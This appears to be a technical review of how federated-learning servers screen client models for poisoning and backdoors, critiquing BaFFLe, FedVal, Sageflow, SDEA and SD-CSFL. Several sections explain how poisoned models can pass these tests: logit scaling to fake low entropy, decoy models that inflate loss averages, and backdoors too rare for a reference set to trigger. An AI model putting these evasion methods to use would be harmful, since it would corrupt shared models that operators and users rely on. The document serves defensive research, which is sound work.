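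These results don't show how much the output comparison contributes, and one experiment suggests the server shouldn't rely on it alone. Rieger and colleagues had the attacker add a penalty during training that kept the poisoned model's ratios close to those of the honest clients' average model. The output comparison then missed the attack, but DeepSight still stopped it using its other measurements.

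### Errors by class in successive models

A server with labelled data can measure the error rate for each class. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) do this for the merged model. They expect one round of honest training to change each class's error rate only slightly, whereas a new backdoor will probably raise it for one or two classes.

For each class $y$, BaFFLe measures two error rates on a dataset $D$. The source-focused error is the fraction of all examples in $D$ that belong to $y$ and that the model misclassifies. The target-focused error is the fraction that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. If $f$ is the last accepted model and $f'$ the new one, the changes are

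$$v^s_y = \text{err}_D(f)^{y\to *} - \text{err}_D(f')^{y\to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \text{err}_D(f)^{*\to y} - \text{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}$$

With ten classes this gives 20 numbers. If $f$ makes no mistakes on a balanced set and $f'$ labels every horse as a deer, then $v^s$ for horses and $v^t$ for deer are both −0.10 and the other 18 numbers are zero. Unlike the predicted class distribution, this measure would also detect a client whose model labels every horse as a deer and every deer as a horse.

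BaFFLe compares the 20 numbers with those from recent rounds using the local outlier factor, which measures how far a point is from its nearest neighbours relative to how far those neighbours are from their own. A value well above 1 means the point is unusually isolated. If the new model's factor exceeds the average factor of the last few accepted models, BaFFLe votes to reject the new model.

Andreina and colleagues had clients run this test on their private data. Each round, the server sends the new merged model and a history of accepted ones to ten random clients. If at least five vote against the new model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one, which also loses the honest clients' work from that round. The history of 21 models takes up about 200 MB, or 20 MB if the server compresses them.

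They also tried the method with the server testing alone on its own data, and with the server as an extra voter. The experiments used 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. One malicious client used model replacement to make the model label either cars on a striped background as birds or a whole class of characters as another. The table shows how often each version rejected a clean model when it used the changes from the last 20 accepted models. All versions rejected every poisoned model at this setting.

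| Dataset and server's share of the data | Clients vote | Server alone | Clients and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 2.1% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2.9% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 2.9% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| FEMNIST, 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 0.5% | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 0.1% | 0% | 17.9% | 0% |

On FEMNIST, the server raised more false alarms as its share of the data shrank, as one would expect from noisier error rates. On CIFAR-10 there was no such pattern, and even with a tenth of the data the server wrongly rejected about one clean model in nine. These false alarms occur partly because the threshold is an average of the values for accepted models, so clean models will often exceed it. Requiring five votes filters out most of them.

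The length of the history also affected detection. With ten rounds, every version missed all the poisoned models on FEMNIST. With 30 rounds, the clients-only version missed between 20% and 60% of them on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 rounds after seeing these results, and each figure comes from five runs with three poisoned updates each, so detection is likely to be worse against an unfamiliar attack.

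Rieger and colleagues object that BaFFLe can detect a backdoor only if the clients that test the model hold trigger examples or if the backdoor disturbs ordinary predictions. On CIFAR-10, Andreina and colleagues kept the trigger examples, striped cars, out of the testing clients' data, and the method still worked, so the attack must have disturbed ordinary predictions. The FEMNIST attack was even easier to detect, since any client with examples of the mislabelled class could see the errors. But a backdoor that builds up over many rounds would change the error rates much less in each round than model replacement, which inserts the backdoor in one.

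Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker that tuned its CIFAR-10 model until it passed BaFFLe's test on the attacker's own images. The server alone missed a third of the poisoned models in two of the three data splits and none in the other, while the clients and server voting together missed none. The attacker can imitate a server's general-purpose test data more easily than the private data of ten random clients.

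### Scoring each client class by class

The server can also use errors by class to weight individual clients. In the method of Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, the server measures each submitted model's loss separately on the reference examples of each class. Let $F_{k,q}$ be client $k$'s loss on class $q$, $\bar F_q$ the average of that loss over all clients, and $\bar F$ the average over all clients and classes. The client's score is

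$$S_k = \sum_{q=1}^{K}\left[s_1\,b_q\,\frac{\bar F_q - F_{k,q}}{D_q} + C s_1\right], \qquad b_q = \max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar F_q}{\bar F}\right)^{s_2}\right)$$

The fraction is positive if the client does better than average on the class. The paper's formula for $D_q$ sums over reference examples but divides by the number of clients. $D_q$ is probably meant to be the clients' average distance from their mean loss. Valadi and colleagues set $C = 3$ and $s_1 = 3$, and add a similar term for the client's overall loss. The server then weights each client's update in proportion to the client's score.

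The multiplier $b_q$ gives more weight to classes that the models handle badly. If the loss on lower-case letters is twice the overall average and $s_2 = 3$, a client's result on those letters counts eight times as much. This helps an honest client that has learned a class most others lack. Each round, the server tries several values of $s_2$ and keeps the one that gives the merged model the lowest reference loss.

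In one CIFAR-10 experiment, malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. The server picked ten of the 40 clients each round. With 10% or 20% of clients malicious, FedVal kept the number of horses mistaken for deer almost as low as without an attack. Removing the 40% of clients with the highest overall loss worked about as well, so this attack doesn't show an advantage to measuring each class separately. Valadi and colleagues call the attack a backdoor, but it needs no trigger and the reference set contains horses, so it is much easier to detect than the striped-car attack.

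The server needed few reference images. A total of 75, or 7.5 per class, was enough to stop the relabelling, and one per class was enough against an attack that pushed the model's parameters in a harmful direction. Valadi and colleagues recommend ten per class.

FedVal's clearest advantage was on classes that few clients had. When 70% of clients had no images of two CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on those classes stayed near zero under most of the methods but recovered under FedVal. On FEMNIST without an attack, FedVal reached 53% accuracy on lower-case letters, compared with 32% for plain averaging.

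Valadi and colleagues also report that FedVal's model kept improving with 80% of clients malicious. The formula alone doesn't explain this. Suppose that, of ten clients, the honest ones all have the same loss on every class and the malicious ones all have the same higher loss. With $b_q = 1$, a single malicious client's loss would be $5D_q$ above the average. Its score would be negative, and the server would presumably exclude it. Two malicious clients would share 3% of the weight. But eight would raise the average so much that their losses would be only $0.625D_q$ above it. They would get 63% of the weight, which is less than the 80% they would get in a plain average but still a majority.

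The adjustable exponent $s_2$ may make up the difference. The server can raise it from 3 to 8 in one round. A class whose loss is 22% above the overall average then gets a multiplier of 4.9, which pushes the eight malicious clients' score on that class just below zero. If this happens, FedVal's success with a malicious majority depends on some classes being harder than others and on the server's search for $s_2$.

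A decoy model with an enormous loss could disguise another poisoned model here, as it could with loss-based clustering. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding clients could manipulate the average, but consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because classification losses have a limit. However, cross-entropy loss has no upper limit unless the software imposes one. For example, if eight honest models have a loss of 0.5 on every class, a poisoned model has a loss of 5, and a decoy has a loss of 1,000, then the decoy gets a negative score but raises both the average and $D_q$. With $b_q = 1$, the poisoned model then gets 11.0% of the weight and each honest model gets 11.1%. Capping each loss, for example at twice the loss of a model that gives every class equal probability, would prevent most of this.

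## Turning scores into decisions about clients

After scoring every model, the server has to decide which ones to merge, and different rules can lead to different decisions from the same scores. Suppose ten clients' models have prediction entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2, and the last two are malicious. A fixed threshold of 1 rejects both malicious clients and one honest one. Clustering the scores into two groups rejects only the malicious pair. Keeping the scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles rejects the malicious pair and four honest clients. Weighting each client by the inverse of its entropy rejects no clients and leaves the malicious pair with 7% of the weight.

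If the two malicious clients left, the threshold would still reject the honest client with a score of 1.2. Clustering would reject the clients with scores of 0.9 and 1.2, because it always makes two groups. The percentile rule would keep only two of the eight honest clients.

| Rule | What the operator must choose | Honest clients at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A score that honest models shouldn't exceed | Those with unusual data or too little training |
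| Removing a fixed number | An upper limit on the number of malicious clients | The worst scorers, whenever fewer clients attack |
| Percentile band | The share of clients to reject | The highest and lowest scorers, in every round |
| Clustering | The clustering method and its settings | The worse-scoring group, even if nobody attacks |
| Reduced weight | How fast weight falls as scores get worse | All stay in, but those with unusual data lose influence |

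### Fixed thresholds and fixed numbers

Other clients can't shift a fixed threshold, but someone has to choose it. Park and colleagues tested Sageflow with entropy thresholds from 0.3 to 10 against the reversed-sign attack on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Thresholds between 1 and 2 worked well on both datasets. Sageflow did badly at 0.3 because it rejected too many clients, and at large thresholds because it accepted the malicious models. With ten classes, entropy can't exceed 2.30, so the two largest thresholds tested, 2.5 and 10, accept every model.

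The usable range covers over 40% of the scale, which supports Park and colleagues' view that a rough choice is enough for this attack. But an operator would have to find a new range for each task, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of classes, from 3.76 for 43 types of traffic sign to 6.26 for 525 bird species.

Sageflow's loss weighting has its own setting, the exponent $\delta$. Under label flipping, values between 1 and 2 worked well. For the backdoor experiments, Park and colleagues raised $\delta$ from 1 to 5 and the entropy threshold from 1 to 2. At $\delta = 5$, a client with twice another's loss gets 1/32 of the other's weight, so an honest client whose loss is high because its data is skewed could be nearly excluded. The backdoor experiments also divided the data differently, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 instead of two classes per client, so the new settings may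 suit the data as much as the attack. A real server would have to use the same settings for every attack.

Whether a fixed threshold works can also depend on the size of the attack. The same version of Zeno+ missed the reversed-sign attack when malicious clients scaled their models down to a tenth, but worked well when they scaled them up tenfold, because the scaled-up models had a higher loss.

Removing a fixed number of clients avoids choosing a cutoff score, but the operator has to know how many clients might attack. Park and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, which removes a set number of outliers, worked when that number was high enough, but its accuracy dropped sharply once there were more malicious clients than it removed. If the number is set too high, the server removes honest clients, even when nobody attacks.

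### Clustering the weights in SDEA

SDEA, Huang and colleagues' defence, clusters clients by the weights the server has learned for them instead of by their entropies. The server treats the group with the lowest average weight as malicious and divides the remaining weight equally among the other clients. If five clients have learned weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.04, the first three get 0.30 each. In their formula, the suspects keep their weights of 0.06 and 0.04, so an honest client placed in that group by mistake loses most, but not all, of its influence.

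Equal weighting makes grouping errors more harmful, because a malicious client that is wrongly accepted gets the same weight as every other accepted client, however low its learned weight was. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is probably not optimal for honest clients.

They compared three clustering methods:

- K-means, which loss-based clustering uses with two groups, needs the number of groups in advance.
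- DBSCAN looks for dense groups, using a distance that the operator chooses.
- FINCH links each client to the one with the nearest weight and puts linked clients in the same group. It needs neither a distance nor a number of groups.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two malicious clients out of ten and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Min-max and min-sum are the attacks that limit how far a poisoned model is from the honest clients' models.

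| Attack | FINCH | K-means | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of labels changed to one wrong class | 67.68% | 61.58% | 68.13% |
| Half of labels changed at random | 65.82% | 59.04% | 66.74% |
| Random noise | 69.21% | 66.03% | 54.62% |
| Small shift | 68.32% | 66.15% | 52.89% |
| Min-max | 69.29% | 66.26% | 33.93% |
| Min-sum | 69.49% | 66.35% | 41.27% |

FINCH beat K-means under every attack, by two to seven points. DBSCAN was slightly better than FINCH when attackers changed labels but far worse when they altered parameters. This would be expected if DBSCAN often put all ten clients in one group, because giving a full share to two clients with bad labels does much less harm than giving it to two with damaged parameters. Small differences in the table mean little, since elsewhere in the paper Huang and colleagues give 67.47% and 67.80% for FINCH under the min-max and min-sum attacks in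 what appears to be the same set-up.

A clustering method can also contain a hidden assumption about the number of attackers. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025) tested a defence called RKD, which clusters clients by how similar their models are and requires a minimum number of clients per group. With 30 clients, 12 of them malicious, a minimum of two let small malicious groups dominate, and the backdoor often worked. A minimum of 20 also made the backdoor work more often. Only 18 clients were honest, so any group of 20 had to include at least two malicious ones. Adjusting the minimum during training worked better than either fixed value.

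### The percentile rule in SD-CSFL

SD-CSFL, the 2026 defence of Alharbi and colleagues that tests models on synthetic images, sets its thresholds by rank. Client $i$'s score $s_i$ is its model's average prediction entropy on those images. The server accepts the client if

$$Q_{\delta/2} \le s_i \le Q_{1-\delta/2}$$

where $Q_p$ is the score below which a fraction $p$ of the clients' scores fall. This $\delta$, unrelated to Sageflow's exponent, is what Alharbi and colleagues call the false-positive budget. They set it to 0.60, so the server accepts scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles. It merges the accepted models and recalculates both thresholds in the next round.

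Recalculating the thresholds adjusts them as the clients' models become more confident during training. A rule based on rank can also catch differences that a fixed threshold would miss. In Alharbi and colleagues' chart for the small-shift attack, every score is below about 0.7, so a threshold of 1 would accept every client shown.

The server sends the new merged model only to accepted clients. The others keep training their own models and get the merged model again once their scores return to the accepted range. This could keep an honest client excluded, because several rounds of training only on its own data would probably make its model more biased and more confident, which would push its entropy into the lower tail.

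Alternatively, the server can send suspected clients the merged model with random noise added at a scale of 0.0001. Malicious clients then can't easily tell that the server has flagged them, and honest clients flagged by mistake stay almost up to date. Alharbi and colleagues also argue that the noise limits what attackers can learn from the model, but noise this small should barely change its predictions. In their tests, this version made accuracy less steady and sometimes made backdoors slightly more successful. They attribute the unsteadiness to the noise, but a more likely cause is that malicious clients could now start from a nearly current model.

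Alharbi and colleagues tested SD-CSFL with 30 clients, of which 6, 12 or 18 were malicious. They used two attacks on accuracy and three backdoors, and repeated each experiment five times. The main results use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. For all three numbers of malicious clients, they report that SD-CSFL had higher accuracy and lower backdoor success than the defences they compared it with.

More skewed data made the defence much weaker. In their appendix, Alharbi and colleagues report results for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and A3FL, a backdoor attack that keeps adapting its trigger as the merged model changes. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy was around 60% and the backdoor worked less than 20% of the time. With 40% malicious, accuracy stayed above 50% but backdoor success reached 40%. With 60% malicious, accuracy stayed above 40% and backdoor success peaked at around 60%.

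### What the percentile rule does with 30 clients

With 30 clients and no tied scores, the printed rule rejects the clients with the nine lowest and nine highest scores in every round and accepts the other 12, whether or not anyone attacks. Alharbi and colleagues expect backdoored models to have higher entropy than honest ones, because learning the backdoor conflicts with learning the ordinary task. The table shows what happens if every malicious client scores higher than every honest one.

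| Malicious clients | Honest clients accepted | Malicious clients accepted | Share of honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 50% |
| 18 | 3 | 9 | 75% |

With 18 malicious clients, three-quarters of the accepted clients are malicious, a higher share than before the test. The rule could reject all 18 only if nine had the lowest scores and nine the highest, but Alharbi and colleagues' charts show higher scores for backdoored models. The printed rule therefore doesn't explain how the defence withstood backdoors when 60% of clients were malicious.

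For the small-shift attack, they argue that malicious scores must exceed the upper threshold because the scores approach the maximum, $\ln K$, and the threshold can't be above it. But the malicious scores help set that threshold. If 12 of 30 clients are malicious and score near the maximum, the 70th percentile falls among their scores and three of them pass. The chart also doesn't support the claim that malicious scores approach the maximum, because scores below 0.7 are far from $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

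The reported detection rates don't fit the rule either. Alharbi and colleagues measured them on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious. They compared the percentile bands with an alternative rule that accepts scores within a set number of standard deviations of the median.

| Accepted scores | Honest rejected, parameter 0.9 | Malicious rejected, parameter 0.9 | Honest rejected, parameter 0.5 | Malicious rejected, parameter 0.5 |
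|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5th to 87.5th percentile | 8% | 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 30th to 70th percentile | 17% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 37.5th to 62.5th percentile | 27% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Median ± 1.5 standard deviations | 2% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| Median ± 0.5 standard deviations | 6% | 93% | 18% | 67% |

At the usual setting, the reported rates with milder skew imply that the server rejected all 12 malicious clients and three of the 18 honest ones, 15 in total. The printed rule rejects 18, so catching all 12 attackers would mean also rejecting six honest clients, or 33% of them. With the widest band, the rule rejects only eight clients, but the reported rates imply about ten. Averaging over rounds can't explain these gaps, because the rule rejects the same number every round.

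A different meaning of the percentages doesn't explain them either. Alharbi and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + F + M}$$

Here $T$ is the number of malicious clients rejected, $F$ the number of honest clients rejected and $M$ the number of malicious clients missed. The usual band rejects 12 malicious and three honest clients, which gives 24/27, or 0.89, as reported. The percentages must therefore be separate shares of the honest and the malicious clients.

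The conflict remains even with 15 clients, the number shown in the charts of individual scores, instead of 30. With six malicious clients out of 15, the rule would have to reject four of the nine honest ones (44%) to catch all the attackers. The appendix describes no other rule. The experiments presumably used a different rule from the printed one, so anyone reimplementing SD-CSFL from the paper would probably get different results.

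The percentile rule's advantage over the median rule is also uncertain when skew is milder. Alharbi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for the percentile rule and 0.85 for the narrower median rule. But the median rule rejects 93% of malicious clients and 6% of honest ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.92. Averaging F1 over separate rounds or runs could explain some of the difference. With more skew, the percentile rule's reported lead is large on either calculation. The median rule also needs an honest majority, because with 18 malicious clients out of 30, the median could be a malicious client's score.

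### Does the false-positive guarantee hold?

The guarantee for SD-CSFL comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. In its standard form, the server would start with scores from $n$ models it knows to be honest and set an upper threshold at the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$$

The method assumes that a new honest score is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The new score then exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\delta$. With 99 honest scores and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five.

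SD-CSFL has no such set of honest scores. It takes its percentiles from the scores it is testing, including those of malicious clients. Alharbi and colleagues state that the rule wrongly rejects at most a share $\delta$ of honest clients if those clients are roughly exchangeable with one another. That doesn't follow, because malicious clients can take up places in the accepted range. If a share $a$ of all clients is malicious and the server rejects a share $\delta$ of all clients, every rejected client could be honest. Counting alone therefore guarantees only that

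$$\text{share of honest clients rejected} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{\delta}{1-a}\right)$$

With $\delta = 0.60$, the server can reject up to 60% of honest clients if nobody attacks, 75% if a fifth of clients are malicious, and 100% if two-fifths or more are. In the 18-attacker example, it rejects 75% of honest clients, more than the guaranteed limit of 60%. When nobody attacks, the guarantee holds only because the rule rejects 60% of clients by design.

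Malicious clients also undermine the more common use of conformal prediction, where clients' scores help a model give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* reports that, with a target of 90%, even a small share of malicious clients severely reduced how often the sets contained the right answer. It proposes a version of conformal prediction that limits these clients' influence.

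A server could keep the guarantee by setting its thresholds using models it trusts. FedGuard does something similar. It trains its classifier on imitation clients before the real training begins, so clients in later rounds can't move the decision boundary. For a conformal guarantee, the imitation clients' data would have to be as skewed as the real clients' data, which the server can't see.

### What wrongful exclusion costs

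Excluding an honest client does little harm if others hold similar data. Suppose instead that only two of 30 clients have pictures of frogs. If nobody attacks and the server accepts 12 clients at random, it leaves out both frog clients in 35% of rounds:

$$\frac{18}{30}\times\frac{17}{29} \approx 0.35$$

In those rounds, the other clients' training tends to make the merged model worse at recognising frogs. Excluding clients by score is worse than excluding them at random, because the same clients can score badly every time. In Huang and colleagues' charts, each honest client had nearly the same entropy under two different attacks. If the frog clients' entropies always fall in one of the tails, the merged model may never learn to recognise frogs. A guarantee about the average share of honest clients rejected doesn't prevent this.

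Overall accuracy can hide the loss, because forgetting one class completely lowers it by at most ten percentage points with ten equally sized classes, and by less than 0.2 points with 525. Alharbi and colleagues measured overall accuracy and backdoor success, neither of which shows whether accuracy fell on particular classes. Their appendix reports good accuracy when nobody attacked, but with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, most clients have examples of most CIFAR-10 classes, so the accepted clients can largely replace the rejected ones. The FedVal experiments measured accuracy on rarer classes directly, and it was near zero with most of the methods tested.

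A detection rate is hard to judge unless the paper also reports how often the server rejects honest clients, since a server that rejects everyone catches every attacker. *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), in which the server tests clients on data from a generative network, reports high rates for both rejecting malicious clients and accepting honest ones. A server can still reject the same honest client every time while rejecting few honest clients on average, so rates for individual clients, or for clients with rare classes, would be more informative.

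A server can avoid penalising clients merely for being unusual by comparing each one with its own past. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) does this with clients' updates and uses no reference data. Every client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses trust if its latest update differs much from its previous one in direction or size. The server then separates trusted from untrusted clients with kernel density estimation, which produces a smooth curve showing where scores are concentrated and where they are sparse. Across six attacks, KeTS beat the best of four other defences by an average of more than 24% on MNIST and 14% on Fashion-MNIST.

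KeTS can still exclude honest clients. If two successive updates point in broadly opposite directions, the client's trust drops to zero. The server picks clients according to trust, so it may not select that client again. A server with reference data could track each client's entropy or loss in the same way. An honest client whose entropy is always 1.3 would then look normal, but so would a malicious client that had sent similar poisoned models from the start.

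## Poisoned models that pass the tests

A poisoned model passes a reference-set test if its scores look like an honest model's. Backdoored models often pass without extra effort by the attacker, because the server's images don't trigger the backdoor. Other poisoned models pass only if the attacker knows the test and adapts the model to it. How well that works depends on what the attacker knows, especially whether the reference images are secret.

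### Backdoors that the reference set doesn't trigger

Suppose a backdoor works on one input in 1,000, such as an unusually painted car, and the server holds 1,200 reference images picked at random. The probability that none of them triggers the backdoor is

$$(1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

If the set does contain one such image, misclassifying it raises the model's error rate by 0.08 percentage points. If the probability of the correct class on that image falls from 0.91 to 0.01, the average loss rises by 0.004, and no class's average probability changes by as much as 0.001. The prediction entropy doesn't change if the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. Honest clients' models differ from one another by far more than this.

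Adding images to the reference set improves detection only slowly. The server needs about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the backdoor, and even then it wouldn't know which of the model's errors came from the backdoor. If the trigger is something the attacker adds to images, such as a pattern of pixels, clean photographs may never contain it. Andreina and colleagues point out that a defender can't measure how often a backdoor works, because only the attacker knows which inputs trigger it.

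The server can detect only a backdoor's side effects. Model replacement has large side effects because the attacker scales up the changes to its model, and Sageflow's loss weighting stopped this attack in almost every attempt. Park and colleagues also tested Sageflow against malicious clients that submitted backdoored models without scaling them. One of the ten clients in each round was malicious, and 20 of the 64 images in each of its training batches carried the trigger. None of the defences they compared fully stopped the backdoor, though Sageflow slowed it noticeably. They think the defences fell short because the poisoned models had almost normal overall accuracy.

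Sageflow's weighting formula would slow the backdoor but not stop it. In these experiments, a client's weight was inversely proportional to the fifth power of its loss. A poisoned model whose loss is 10% higher than that of nine equally good honest models gets 6.5% of the total weight instead of 10%, and one with the same loss as the others gets the full 10%. An attacker that takes part in every round can therefore keep strengthening the backdoor, as long as its updates strengthen it more each round than honest training weakens it.

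Backdoors planted early in training may not last. Andreina and colleagues planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, before they switched on BaFFLe, their test of the merged model's errors by class. On CIFAR-10, each backdoor largely disappeared within a round because the model was still changing quickly. The same happened on FEMNIST, though less clearly. After the test started in round 530, it missed only one poisoned update across the two datasets. A server may therefore be able to leave the test off at first, when it would also raise the most false alarms.

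### Do backdoors raise entropy?

SDEA, which chooses clients' weights by entropy, is designed to counter attacks on overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoored model could be hard to tell from an honest one by entropy, because their predictions could be equally confident, but none of the six attacks they tested was a backdoor.

Alharbi and colleagues report much better results for entropy. Their method, SD-CSFL, applies a percentile rule to entropy on synthetic images, and they write that it reduced backdoor success by 80% compared with other defences. They expect a backdoor to make a model less certain even on clean images.

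These two positions may describe different backdoors. In the SD-CSFL experiments, malicious clients put the trigger in half of their training data, which could well disturb their models' ordinary predictions. But the striped-car attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged. DeepSight's filter also missed more poisoned models when attackers poisoned less of their data. Repeating the SD-CSFL experiments with smaller shares of poisoned data would show how much of the 80% depends on heavy poisoning.

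Alharbi and colleagues' main results include no attack in which the attacker measured its own model's entropy and tried to bring it into the accepted range. All five attacks in the main experiments come from earlier papers. Alharbi and colleagues call them adaptive and chose them for their ability to evade defences, but an attack can adapt to the merged model without adapting to the test. A3FL, for example, changes its trigger as training proceeds.

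Alharbi and colleagues published their code and synthetic images, so a malicious client could compute the same score as the server. It wouldn't know the exact accepted range, which depends on the other clients' scores in that round, but it could estimate the range by training honest models on its own data. The 80% reduction is therefore evidence about attackers who don't take the entropy score into account.

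### What an attacker may know

An attacker may know the server's rule, its reference data or its past decisions. A defence should withstand an attacker who knows the rule, since researchers publish these rules and many people may have access to the server's software. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that tests each client's model on other clients' private data. It assumes the attacker knows every procedure and setting, but not the honest clients' data, model updates or random choices.

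*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes an even stronger attacker, who also sees every honest update before submitting their own. The reasoning, taken from cryptography, is that a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand any weaker one. The paper reports that its attacks broke existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. Clients in a real system wouldn't normally see one another's updates, so these results describe a worst case. The paper's list of what the attacker knows doesn't include data held only by the server, so this data could be one of the few things a defender can still hide.

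Keeping the reference images secret doesn't hide what kind of images they are. Choi and colleagues assume that each malicious client has a clean dataset from before the attacker took over the client. If the server's images come from the same source, the attacker can use the client's clean images to estimate how the server will score a model. The attacker still can't fit the model to the particular test images, because those are secret.

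Attackers can also learn from past decisions. All clients receive the merged model, so an attacker can check whether its backdoor works or whether the model moved in the intended direction. Some defences reveal more, as the table shows.

| Defence | Who can see the reference data | How clients can learn about past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sageflow | Possibly anyone, if the data are public | From changes in the merged model |
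| FedGuard | Every client | From changes in the merged model |
| SD-CSFL | Anyone, if the server uses the published images | A rejected client doesn't get the new merged model |
| BaFFLe | Each tester sees only its own data | After a rejection, the server goes back to the previous model |
| SLVR | Each client sees only its own data | From changes in the merged model |

### Why confidence is the easiest score to fake

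Multiplying all of a model's raw scores $z_q$ by a positive number $a$ changes its confidence but not its predicted classes, so its accuracy stays the same. Its entropy $H$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the original raw scores, weighted by the model's probabilities after the scaling. The variance is positive unless all the scores are equal, so entropy falls steadily as $a$ grows. It approaches the maximum, $\ln K$, when $a$ is close to zero, and approaches zero when $a$ is large and one class has the top score.

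The same set of predictions can therefore have almost any average entropy. A one-sided threshold like Sageflow's can't rule out a set of wrong predictions, because a model can make them with low entropy. A two-sided range like SD-CSFL's can't either, because some value of $a$ will put the average inside it. SDEA's measure is harder to satisfy because it also rewards varied predictions. A model that always predicts the same class still does badly, but one that makes varied wrong predictions can do well.

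Loss on labelled data is different. Suppose a model gives one wrong class a raw score of 0.8 and the other nine classes, including the correct one, 0. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the scores by ten.

| Measurement | Original scores | Scores ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Wrong | Wrong |
| Entropy | 2.26 | 0.03 |
| Loss | 2.42 | 8.00 |

The larger scores give the model the low entropy of a confident honest model, so it passes the entropy test, but they also more than triple its loss. Sageflow benefits from using both measures. It gives models with higher loss less weight, so getting a bad model past the entropy filter can reduce that model's influence. An attacker could avoid this penalty by keeping the model accurate on the reference data, but would then have to give up most of the damage to overall accuracy.

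An entropy test is still useful against attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it, as in the reversed-sign attack that Park and colleagues used.

### What happens when every client has the test images

FedGuard makes honest clients memorise a few labelled images, so it has to give those images to every client, including malicious ones. Jiang and colleagues tested it against seven attacks, none of which was designed to make a poisoned model pass its test. Their description of the attacker is broader than their experiments and allows malicious clients to have access to honest clients' models.

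A malicious client can run its own model on the shared images before submitting it. The client doesn't know exactly where the server's classifier separates honest models from malicious ones, but it knows that honest models are confident and correct on these images. Passing the test therefore shows that a model recognises six or seven images it was supposed to learn, but shows little about how it performs on the rest of MNIST.

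The server can't solve this by keeping the images secret, because clients need them for training. Sending new images each round wouldn't help much either, since clients would still receive them before submitting their models. The server could add some secret images to the test, but honest clients wouldn't have memorised those. A client that had only seen 3s and 8s might do badly on them, which is the problem FedGuard was designed to avoid.

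FedGuard's results when 90% of clients are malicious are therefore strong evidence only about attackers who don't adapt to its test. A better experiment would let malicious clients test their models on the shared images before submitting them, and then measure accuracy on images that neither the clients nor the server had used.

### What a secret reference set guarantees

If the server's labelled images are a random sample of the inputs that matter, and the attacker chose its model without any information about them, the model can't do much better on the test than it does in general. Let $E$ be the model's true error rate, $\hat E$ its error rate on $n$ reference images and $\epsilon$ a margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives

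$$P(E - \hat E \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

To find the margin that the true error exceeds at most 5% of the time, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 1,200 reference images, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If a model gets 10% of them wrong, the server can be fairly sure that the model's true error rate is below 13.5%.

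The server tests many models, however, and some will do better than they deserve by luck. If 3,000 useless models each guess at random between two classes, the best of them will probably get about 55% of 1,200 images right. To cover $M$ models at once, the server can divide the 5% risk among them:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(20M)}{2n}}$$

For 3,000 models, such as those from 30 clients over 100 rounds, the margin is 6.8 points, less than twice the margin for one model. There is at most a 5% chance that any of the 3,000 has a true error more than 6.8 points above its measured error, provided that all of them were fixed before the server drew its images.

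The guarantee holds whatever attack the malicious clients use. It also holds however many of them there are, because it applies to each model separately. But it has several limits.

The test doesn't detect rare backdoors. A backdoor that affects one input in 1,000 adds at most 0.1 points to the error rate, far less than the margin. Reducing the margin for a single model to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. More precise formulas require fewer images if the model makes very few other errors, but no formula helps if the trigger never occurs in the data the server samples from.

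The guarantee also doesn't determine which error rate the server should accept. If an honest client's model has learned only two of ten equally common classes, it misclassifies 80% of the images. If the server accepts that error rate, the guarantee allows a poisoned model to have a true error rate of about 83.5%. The server can set a stricter limit if it tests the merged model instead, because averaging should correct much of the bias in honest clients' models. Over 100 rounds, it would test only 100 merged models, which gives a margin of 5.6 percentage points.

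The server needs to cap each image's loss because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to measurements with a limited range. With a cap of 4.61, twice the loss of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability, the margin for one model is 0.16. Without a cap, rare images with very large losses could raise the true average far above the measured one.

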